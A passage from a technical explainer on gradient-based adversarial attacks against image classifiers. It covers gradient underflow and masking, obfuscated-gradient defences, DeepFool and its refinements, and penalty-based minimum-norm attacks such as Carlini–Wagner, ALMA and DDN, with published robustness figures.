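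With two classes and t = cΔ, the quantity to maximise is t/(1 + exp(t)), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. MIFPE's choice of t = 1 already reaches 97% of the maximum. With ten classes and nine tied rivals, the best value is about 2.1, and t = 1 reaches 70%. In general, the paper gives

t* = ΔB(B − 1)/(−S),

where B is the sum of exp(c(fⱼ − f₍₁₎)) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by fⱼ − f₍₁₎. This looks like an explicit formula, but B and S themselves depend on t, so an attacker has to solve the equation numerically.

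The same rule applies to a targeted attack that has already reached its target. In the other two cases (an untargeted attack that has already caused an error and a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded), the relevant coefficient keeps growing with c. For these, the paper uses the largest scale at which the relevant class's exponential doesn't underflow, while keeping t at least 1. For the targeted attack, this makes the loss behave much like a logit margin against the leading class.

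Assuming a fixed error is reasonable for the correct class's entry, because the computer calculates it by subtracting 1 from a number close to 1. At a margin of 15, rounding can already change that entry by 10% or more. But the analysis overstates the error in the other classes' entries, because floating-point numbers keep their relative precision until they come close to underflow.

The new loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes t* at every step. In untargeted attacks of 100 steps, it was only slightly stronger than MIFPE:

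| Model | Cross-entropy | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09% | 29.32% | 29.28% | 28.86% |
| Robustness library, ImageNet | 32.16% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

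T-MIFPE was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet models in the study. Yu, Xu and colleagues derived scales for targeted attacks but did not test them.

### What the remedies cost

Higher precision slows computation and only raises the margins at which the gradient becomes zero. With 64-bit arithmetic, ballot image A would have a non-zero gradient, but the neural level sets model has margins in the thousands, so its gradients would still underflow. The whole backward pass also has to run in 64 bits, because a gradient of 10⁻⁴³ can round to zero in 32-bit layers. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit models. They did consider turning off TF32, a faster format with fewer digits that PyTorch uses for convolutions on Nvidia chips, and said this would make training ten times slower. Turning it off would make the logits more accurate, but it would not help with a margin of 97.8, since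 TF32 has the same exponent range as ordinary 32-bit numbers.

Barron and colleagues' correction takes very little extra computation. Their version of cross-entropy never adds the rivals' exponentials to 1 before taking the logarithm, so the correct class's gradient entry, like the others, stays nonzero up to a margin of about 88. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard software returns a loss of zero, while theirs returns the correct small number. They designed it for training and did not test it in attacks. It would restore the missing part of the gradient for ballot image B but would not help with image A.

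Random starts multiply the computation an attack needs by the number of starts. They help only if some starting points have a usable gradient, and a little noise rarely lowers a margin of 98 below the threshold. Mahmood and colleagues add that the gradient can still become zero after the first step.

Changing the loss takes much less computation. The logit margin, a fixed rescaling and MIFPE all use the same forward and backward pass as cross-entropy, with a few extra operations on the logits. T-MIFPE also solves for t*, which takes little computation compared with a pass through the network. For two classes, the logit margin is enough, because the gradients of all these losses would have the same direction if computed exactly. For more classes, MIFPE is a good default, since it was at least as strong as the logit margin on every model Yu and Xu tested.

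Rescaling can't fix every failed attack. On the MMA-trained CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack. Most of that gap must come from something other than the scale of the logits.

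## When hidden layers give a missing or misleading gradient

Changing the loss restores the gradient only if the gradient vanished at the softmax. The gradient of any loss still passes back through the same hidden layers, where it can also vanish.

For a network with L hidden layers, the gradient of a class margin is

∇m_k(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … W_Lᵀ D_L (v_y − v_k).

This is the two-layer formula from the first section with more factors. Each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the activation function's slope at each unit of one layer. When the product is multiplied out, each entry of the gradient is a sum over all paths from the corresponding input to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it, so a zero slope at one unit removes the contribution of every path through that unit.

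### What each kind of layer does to the product

The slope of a sigmoid unit is never more than 1/4, so ten sigmoid layers multiply the gradient along each path by at most 4⁻¹⁰, about one millionth, not counting the weights. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 when its input z is 0 but only 0.00018 when z is 5. When z is above about 9, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and software that computes the slope as 1 − tanh²(z) gets exactly zero.

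When some hidden units saturate and others don't, the gradient underweights the saturated units, including any that a longer step would bring back to the steep part of the curve. This can change the gradient's signs, so it affects even an attack that uses only those signs. If the contributions from all paths shrank by the same factor, the signs would stay the same until the numbers rounded to zero.

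An inactive ReLU unit has a slope of zero, so the gradient is correct for the current activation region but omits the effect of units that a small step would switch on. This is why the attack on the one-input network in the first section moved in the wrong direction from x = 0.9, where the unit that lowers the score was off. If a whole layer is off, the network is constant in that region and the gradient is zero.

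Rounding and threshold layers are worse for the attacker. Their output is flat between jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. If the whole image passes through such a layer, the gradient is zero even when the prediction depends heavily on the image.

Depth can make the gradient extremely small or large even when every slope is reasonable. If each of 100 layers halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

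### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year. Each argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows necessarily from the way someone designed the defence. They distinguish three kinds:

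- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation such as rounding, or because it is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computation, typically a defence that runs a second network many times to clean the image.

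To get around a shattered gradient, the attack runs the defended network unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the layer that shatters the gradient with a similar differentiable function. Many of the defences clean the image with a function g and then classify g(x). Since g(x) is close to x, the identity function works as the replacement, and the attack uses the classifier's gradient at g(x). This gradient is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps. Using the replacement on the forward pass as well worked far less well or not at all, presumably because the attack was then optimising against a different network.

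To attack a randomised defence, the attacker draws several random versions of it at each step and follows the mean of their gradients. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. One defence switched off hidden units at random, and its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single step along the gradient from one draw. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging the gradients from ten draws per step.

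Another defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros, which gives 12,528 possible versions of a 299-by-299 image. Its designers thought it was computationally impossible to attack a large number of these versions, so they attacked a small fixed set instead. The resulting perturbations worked on that set but failed on other versions. Drawing new random versions at each step of the attack solved this problem without covering all of them.

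| Defence | What hides the gradient | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Thresholds on each pixel value | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Thresholds on each pixel value | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of several image transformations | Non-differentiable and random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
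| PixelDefend | Repeated runs of a generative model | 46% | 9% |

For comparison with the second row, adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers trained the network on examples from an attack adapted to this encoding. That attack was weak, so the network learned less than it would have without the encoding.

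Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. They showed that this principle is unsound by finding adversarial images that the model could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. This attack failed in practice because the search for the closest image is imperfect and alters the adversarial images. A second attack, which used a smooth stand-in for the search, succeeded on only 45% of images.

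The defenses in the two remaining papers used adversarial training and did not hide gradients. The better one, which trains on projected gradient attacks, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This defense has held up well. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a network the same way, and it kept 44.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at nearly the same perturbation budget.

Later evaluations found overestimated robustness in defences without rounding, randomness or unusual depth. Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences based on adversarial training and found that six looked considerably more robust under the best earlier single attack than under theirs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2025) describes a fully differentiable front end that still makes gradient attacks fail. The researchers label this gradient masking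 in their published code.

### When one term of the margin outweighs the other

An attack can reduce the class margin f_y − f_k by lowering the correct class's score or raising the rival's. The gradient adds the two directions. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates and the sum points in a poor direction.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has a single input. The following numbers produce the same effect. Let the perturbation δ range from −2 to 2, and let

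f_k = 1 − 1.5δ, and f_y = 2 − 2δ for δ between −0.5 and 0.5,

with f_y staying at 3 to the left of that interval and at 1 to the right. At δ = 0 the margin is 1. Moving right lowers f_y by 2 per unit and f_k by 1.5, so the margin shrinks and the attack goes right. At δ = 0.5 the margin is 0.75, and from there it only grows. The errors lie to the left of δ = −4/3, where the rival's score has risen past 3. An attack that ignored f_y and only raised f_k would go straight there, although f_y rises at first.

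For an image, the two terms can conflict at thousands of pixels at once. Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance using only the input values where the terms pull in opposite directions. They group these values by whether the rival's term or the correct class's term is stronger, add up the absolute net gradient in each group, and divide the larger sum by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means the two groups are balanced.

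This ratio is a warning sign and doesn't measure robustness. The MART defence had a higher ratio than two others, yet it was 11 and 34 percentage points more robust under their strongest single untargeted attack. The ratio describes the gradient at one point and can fall as the attack proceeds.

A cleaner test changes only the attack's loss. With 20 steps of projected gradient descent, raising only the rival's score worked better than attacking the full margin on four defences with a high ratio, but worse on a network with standard adversarial training and a low ratio. For one image, the margin stayed flat in the direction that lowered the correct class's score and fell sharply in the opposite direction.

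The Margin Decomposition attack, whose two-stage design PMA later borrowed, builds on this. It optimizes one term of the margin for 20 steps, then the full margin for 80. The first stage moves the image to a point where the gradient of the full margin is more useful. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Defence | Projected gradient, cross-entropy | Projected gradient, logit margin | Auto-PGD, DLR | Margin Decomposition | Margin Decomposition, each rival separately | AutoAttack |
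|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 37.54% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.72% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 37.03% | 36.61% |
| Sensible training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.87% | 34.19% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 55.07% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.51% | 52.54% |

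In the first four rows, cross-entropy and the logit margin fail by almost the same amount, so softmax saturation can't be the cause. Margin Decomposition, which splits the margin, does much better, but these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from the splitting, because it also starts with steps of twice the budget, while the projected gradient attacks use steps of a tenth of the budget throughout. Targeted DLR, which attacks each rival without splitting anything, reached 37.53% on the first defence, practically the same as the split attack with separate rivals. Attacking the terms in turn therefore adds little when there is enough compute for a run against every rival.

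Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is one cause. This training technique replaces the label's single 1 with a smaller number and spreads the rest over the other classes, which makes the competing classes' scores more alike and, they argue, flattens their gradients. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy under projected gradient descent from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under Margin Decomposition, robust accuracy fell from 44.70% to 44.54%, so label smoothing had not made the network more robust. An undefended network with label smoothing had 10.86% robust accuracy under projected gradient descent and 0% under Margin Decomposition.

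### Gradients from the hidden features

An attacker can also avoid the later layers altogether. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, attach a small classifier to each block of hidden layers. It averages every feature over the image and computes class scores from the averages. They train these classifiers on the ordinary training data while keeping the network itself fixed. The gradient of a classifier attached after layer l is

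W₁ᵀ D₁ … W_lᵀ D_l u,

where u depends only on the attached classifier. Any saturation or cancellation after layer l has dropped out of the product. The idea should therefore help when the later layers hide the gradient and do nothing when the first layer does, because every path still goes through that one.

The attack has to fool the original network, not just the attached classifier, but wrong features in the middle of a network tend to produce wrong features further on. Yu, Gao and Xu attacked the hidden blocks of seven defended models one at a time, ignoring the output, and the resulting images often fooled the whole model when the ordinary attack did not. They conclude that a flat loss at the output doesn't mean the hidden features are stable. The second-to-last block was the weakest point in most models.

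The full LAFEAT attack mixes the output's logits with those of one attached classifier, after dividing each set by the gap between its two largest logits, as MIFPE does. Once the attached classifier is wrong, the attack drops it so that the remaining steps concentrate on the real output. Yu, Gao and Xu found LAFEAT stronger than AutoAttack across a wide range of defences. LAFEAT also uses momentum, shrinking steps and a separate run for each rival class, so that comparison doesn't isolate the value of the hidden features, and the attacks on single blocks are better evidence of it.

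An earlier paper, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable even when the networks are robust at the input. Its attack through these layers performed about as well as ordinary projected gradient descent, so hidden features are probably most useful against defences that mislead the ordinary attack.

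### Small ReLU networks for intrusion detection

Two studies from 2026 present resistance to gradient attacks as a benefit of how a network is built or trained. The first, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect malicious computer traffic. The configurations varied in the number of hidden layers (one to five), the number of input features (12 to 123), the activation function (one of three), and whether training used dropout, which switches off random units. The attacks were FGSM and two closely related iterative methods.

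The most robust design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.5 on features that mostly have a standard deviation of 1, the attacks changed fewer than 30% of this network's correct predictions. They changed more than 50% and more than 60% for two deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 features, even though both had been adversarially trained. For deeper networks with tanh or ELU units, the success rate approached 100%.

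Part of this advantage could be real, since linear classifiers with fewer inputs are harder to attack under an ℓ∞ budget. But the comparison with adversarial training changes the depth, the features and the training at once, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

elShehaby and Matrawy themselves credit ReLU's advantage to gradient masking: inactive units pass back no gradient, so the attack finds fewer ways to change the input. If that's right, the low success rate describes the attack and says little about the distance to the boundary. They didn't try a gradient-free attack, or examples computed on one of the tanh networks, either of which could have separated the two explanations. The small network also classified 99.94% of ordinary traffic correctly, and the ballot-scanner networks showed that cross-entropy can lose its gradient on such easy tasks. A network with one hidden layer and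 30 inputs is probably small enough for an exact method to settle the question.

One supporting result is also hard to believe. The study defines the confidence drop as the fall in the correct class's probability, and reports that this drop was smallest for the deepest networks, which the attacks fooled most often. But a network that was confident and correct can't change its prediction without a large fall in that probability. The measurement may have used the probability of whichever class the network predicted.

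### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

The second study, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026), gives enough numbers to test its claim. It trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picked a class, half the time at random, and learned from a reward of 1 if the class was correct. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary supervised networks.

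The main result is for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacked using projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget of 7. Robust accuracy was 5.00% after supervised training and 55.77% after reinforcement learning, while accuracy on clean images fell by only about two points. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to how the gradients changed during the attack. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the supervised network, so the steps kept moving in similar directions, and about −0.2 in the network trained with reinforcement learning, so the steps partly cancelled out.

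| Attack on the six-layer network | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, ℓ2, 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Projected gradient, ℓ2, 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| Examples computed on the supervised network, ℓ2, 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% |

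The advantage almost disappears in the last three rows. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find. They describe Square Attack as an ℓ∞ attack and don't name the norm for Auto-PGD, but they ran the same attacks on both networks.

The ℓ∞ results support this point more strongly than the paper states. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 16/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48. Every image that the ℓ∞ attack fooled at 16/255 therefore has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. The true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 4.18%, but accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 65.52%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for more than 60% of the images.

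The attack also fails on ordinary networks. Under the same ℓ2 attack, a supervised ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy and a pretrained one kept 67.61%. An undefended network is very unlikely to be that robust to a budget of 7, which allows an average change of about 32/255 per value, although Zou and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture.

Small gradients, the other half of Zou and colleagues' explanation, shouldn't matter in principle, because the ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length before each step. But software often adds a safeguard against division by zero, which can make the step much too short when the gradient is extremely small. An ℓ∞ step avoids this problem because it uses only the gradient's signs. This effect would account for both the ResNet results and the gap between the norms, but Zou and colleagues didn't test it.

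Reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training looks better. On CIFAR-10, the combined network kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 32.41% under Square Attack, compared with 24.87% and 19.55% for supervised adversarial training. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But if the adversarially trained networks followed the same schedules as those trained without adversarial examples, the reinforcement learning network made twenty times as many passes through the data, which alone might explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, the gain was about one point under Square Attack, and the supervised network was slightly ahead under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

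## Finding the smallest perturbation by repeated linearisation

For an affine classifier, a single projection gives the smallest perturbation. In a deep network, the same projection can stop short of the decision boundary or go far past it, because the gradient changes along the way. DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, therefore repeats the linearisation and projection at each new point until the prediction changes.

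### The algorithm

DeepFool starts at x₀ = x. As long as the network still predicts the original class y, it repeats four operations:

1. At the current point xᵢ, compute the class margin m_k(xᵢ) and its gradient ∇m_k(xᵢ) for every rival class k.
2. Estimate the distance to each rival's boundary as m_k(xᵢ)/‖∇m_k(xᵢ)‖₂, and choose the rival j with the smallest estimate.
3. Compute the step rᵢ = −m_j(xᵢ) ∇m_j(xᵢ)/‖∇m_j(xᵢ)‖₂².
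4. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.

At the end, the attack adds up all the steps and multiplies the sum by 1.02.

The first operation replaces the curved region of class y with a polyhedron, and the next two project xᵢ onto its nearest face. DeepFool builds a new polyhedron at every point, so the chosen rival class can change between steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough in their experiments. They describe the search as greedy and give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

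### Newton's method and the overshoot

With two classes, the attacker needs a point where a single score f equals zero. If the input is one number, DeepFool moves from x to x − f(x)/f′(x), which is one step of Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With many inputs, the solutions r of the linearised equation f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r = 0 form a hyperplane, and DeepFool takes the shortest one. Numerical analysts already knew this extension of Newton's method as the normal flow method.

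The score f(x) = eˣ − 1 has its boundary at x = 0. Starting from x = 2, the first four iterates are 1.135, 0.457, 0.090 and 0.004. They approach zero quickly but never cross it, because the curve bends upwards and each tangent line reaches zero before the curve does. In exact arithmetic, the prediction would never change. Multiplying the total perturbation by the factor of 1.02 moves the input across the boundary. After four steps, this changes the perturbation from −1.996 to −2.036, which puts the input at −0.036. A program has to test the lengthened perturbation inside the loop or limit the number of steps, because otherwise the loop would not end.

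A curve that bends the other way causes the opposite error. The score f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ also has its boundary at zero, but at x = 2 it is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.135. The first step has length 6.39 and ends at −4.39. The prediction has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns a perturbation more than three times as long as necessary. Searching back along the step for the boundary would correct this, but DeepFool doesn't do this.

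The iterates converge if the boundary is close enough relative to the curvature. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz and ‖∇f(x)‖₂² is at least 2L·f(x), the same condition that guarantees success for a single step. After a step of length s, the remaining score is at most ½Ls², and the gradient's norm has decreased by at most Ls. So the next step is at most half as long, and the condition holds again at the new point. The iterates therefore converge to a boundary point whose distance from x is at most twice the length of the first step.

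*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) states a similar theorem, which requires a boundary point within a distance of (ζ/L)², where ζ is the smallest gradient length nearby. The printed condition can't be right, because ζ/L is already a length. With the square, whether the condition holds would depend on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

Their measurements suggest that ordinary networks don't meet the correct condition either. For a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, the largest second derivative at an image, divided by the gradient's length, averaged 74. The boundary is typically about 0.1 from the image, so the product of this ratio and the distance is about 7, but the condition requires at most 0.5. DeepFool still reaches the boundary in a few steps, so the condition is much stricter than it needs to be in practice.

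### Other norms

For another norm, DeepFool uses that norm's affine formulas to choose the rival class and compute the step, replacing the weights with the gradients of the margins. None of these versions keeps pixel values within their allowed range, so an attacker who needs a valid image must clip the result and check that the network still misclassifies it.

### A boundary that the gradient misses

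Recomputing the gradient doesn't help if none of the points that DeepFool visits reveals the nearer boundary. Take the score

f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)

and start from (1, 0). The score there is 2. The second ReLU unit is off, so the gradient is (−1, 0) and DeepFool moves to (3, 0), where the score is exactly zero. The perturbation has length 2, or 2.04 after the overshoot.

The smallest perturbation has length 4/√5, about 1.79, and leads to (1.8, 1.6). Reaching that point requires raising x₂, which has no effect on the score until x₂ exceeds 1. The gradient's x₂ component is therefore zero both at the start and at (3, 0), so DeepFool does not raise x₂. With the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool again finds a perturbation of size 2, while the minimum is 4/3.

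At (3, 0), the perturbation also meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is the shortest one in its neighbourhood. To find a shorter one, the attacker would have to start somewhere else or examine the other activation regions.

### The experiments of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented DeepFool in 2016 and compared it with FGSM and the older penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by that of the image, then averaged the ratios.

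| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not run |

For GoogLeNet, the FGSM perturbations were about 25 times as large as DeepFool's. This ratio exaggerates the benefit of repeating the linear step, because DeepFool found a separate perturbation size for each image, while FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset. That ε was the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, so the more resistant images determined the perturbation size for all the others.

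The choice of norm also favoured DeepFool, because FGSM takes an ℓ∞ step and the table measures ℓ2 length. When the researchers ran the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool on the four smaller networks and measured ℓ∞ size, FGSM's perturbations were only 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's.

The comparison with the penalty method is fairer, since both attacks look for a small ℓ2 perturbation of each image. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations and was much faster. On the Network in Network model, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the penalty method took more than 50.

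The researchers also trained the four smaller networks for five more epochs on perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust, while training on FGSM's examples sometimes made a network less robust. They suspected that some of FGSM's perturbations were large enough to change the digit itself. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also reduced the benefit, which supports this explanation. But they measured robustness with DeepFool, which favoured the networks trained on DeepFool's examples.

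Later tests showed that DeepFool can greatly overestimate robustness. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The network kept 38.3% accuracy under DeepFool but only 0.2% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. With a budget of 1.5, an adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93.1% accuracy under DeepFool, but 67.3% when they used the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks had found for each image.

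### Why the summed steps can be too long

Each DeepFool step is the shortest one from the current point, but the attacker wants the shortest perturbation from the original image. A small network shows the difference. Let

f(x) = 8 − 4x₁ + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 2)

and start from (0, 0), where the score is 8 and the gradient is (−4, 0). DeepFool moves to (2, 0). The ReLU unit is now on, the score is 2, and the gradient is (−2, −1). The next step, (0.8, 0.4), ends on the boundary at (2.8, 0.4), so the two steps add up to a perturbation of length 2.83. The nearest boundary point is (2.4, 1.2), at a distance of 2.68. DeepFool went too far to the right in its first step and had no way to take any of it back.

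SuperDeepFool adds a correction. Once DeepFool has reached a point x + r, the attack computes the gradient g there and keeps only the part of r that is parallel to it:

r → (r·g) g/‖g‖₂².

If the score is affine nearby, the part that the projection discards only adds length. In the example, projecting (2.8, 0.4) onto the direction (2, 1) gives (2.4, 1.2), the exact minimum. When the boundary is curved, the projected point may fall back into the original class. The attack then runs DeepFool from that point and projects again, repeating until the projected point is misclassified.

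The correction relies on the fact that a smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and, where the boundary is smooth, is perpendicular to it. DeepFool's perturbations often lacked both properties. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, many of them still changed the prediction after Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues had shortened them by almost a tenth. The cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint averaged only 0.14, where 1 would mean that the perturbation was perpendicular to the boundary. SuperDeepFool raised this average to 0.72. On a small LeNet, DeepFool already averaged 0.89, so the misalignment is much worse in more complex networks.

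Projecting too often can also cause trouble, because repeated projection without DeepFool steps can shrink the perturbation to zero. On CIFAR-10, the median perturbation was 0.15 for DeepFool, 0.13 with one projection after every step, and 0.14 with three projections after every step. The smallest median, 0.10, came from running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection, which took 32 gradients per image instead of 14.

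The projection can't improve DeepFool's result in the earlier two-unit example. DeepFool's perturbation there, (2, 0), is already parallel to the gradient at the perturbed point, so SuperDeepFool leaves it unchanged.

### Penalty methods

A penalty method adds the size of the perturbation to a term that penalises correct classification, then minimises the sum in many small steps without predicting where the boundary lies. It recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved boundary. The size term also keeps moving the image back towards the original, so an unnecessary change made early in the search need not remain in the final perturbation.

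Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖δ‖₂² plus the cross-entropy loss for a chosen class, and chose the constant c by line search. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients and can keep pixel values within limits. Carlini and Wagner applied the constant to the classification loss instead, and replaced cross-entropy with the positive part of a logit margin.

For an affine score, the right constant has a formula. The perturbation that minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(0, f(x + δ)) is −(c/2)w until it reaches the boundary, which happens at

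c = 2f(x)/‖w‖₂².

With w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, this is 1.6. Multiplying all weights and biases by ten lowers it to 0.16 without moving the boundary. In a deep network, the score and the gradient also differ from image to image, so no single constant suits every image. For one MNIST network, Rony and colleagues found that the best constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

A constant that is too small leaves the prediction unchanged. In the affine case, one that is too large does no harm in principle, because the minimum stays on the boundary. On a deep network, the size of the perturbation then has little effect on the early steps, and the search can end at a worse solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest constant that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could find with any constant,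 and in 98% it was within 30%.

They keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by optimising a new variable w, unrelated to the weights above:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, and any optimiser can work on w without clipping. The derivative of a pixel value v with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), so a pixel that is almost black or white hardly changes at first. This may be why the substitution did not clearly help. For random target classes on MNIST, the mean perturbation was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with ordinary steps followed by clipping. Clipping inside the objective was worse, at 4.11, because a pixel beyond its limit then has no gradient to bring it back.

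To avoid poor local minima, Carlini and Wagner also start the search from several random points no further from the image than the best adversarial example found so far. In the two-unit example, these points lie in a disc of radius 2 around (1, 0). The second unit is on in about a fifth of the disc's area, where x₂ is above 1, and a search from there can find the nearer boundary.

The search over c means the attack needs many gradient computations. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 binary-search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or up to 200,000 gradients for one image. Most of these iterations were a precaution, since 1,000 iterations came within 5% of the final result 92% of the time. Rony and colleagues used nine search steps and stopped early when progress ended, but still needed an average of 54,007 gradients on MNIST and 21,309 on ImageNet.

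### Adjusting the constant during the run

An augmented Lagrangian method replaces the fixed constant with a multiplier that changes during the search. In the textbook form, the multiplier grows while the constraint (here, that the prediction must be wrong) is violated and shrinks when the solution satisfies it by a margin. An additional term penalises large violations more heavily. In the affine example, the multiplier would settle at 1.6, the value that binary search finds through separate runs.

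Textbook methods solve a complete minimisation problem before each update to the multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found this too slow to compete with existing attacks. Its attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step, and smooths the multiplier with a moving average so that one unusual gradient doesn't disrupt the search. Like other penalty methods, ALMA handles nonlinearity by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one, but it needs only one run.

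The distance term can be almost any differentiable measure. Besides ℓ1 and ℓ2, ALMA supports a standard formula for colour difference and two measures of how similar images look. A projection-based attack can't easily use the last three, because it would need to find the closest image within a given perceptual distance at every step.

The number of steps still affects how small a perturbation an attack finds. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained for certified robustness, ALMA with 1,000 steps succeeded on every image with a median perturbation of 1.26. With 100 steps, the median was about four times as large. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 90,000 gradients on the same network and succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images.

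### Separating direction from length

Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), needs no constant because the size of the perturbation isn't part of the objective. The attack keeps the image on a sphere of radius ε around the original and changes the radius according to the prediction. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy.
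2. Multiply ε by 1.05 if the current image is still classified correctly, or by 0.95 if it is misclassified.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε, then clip and round the pixel values.

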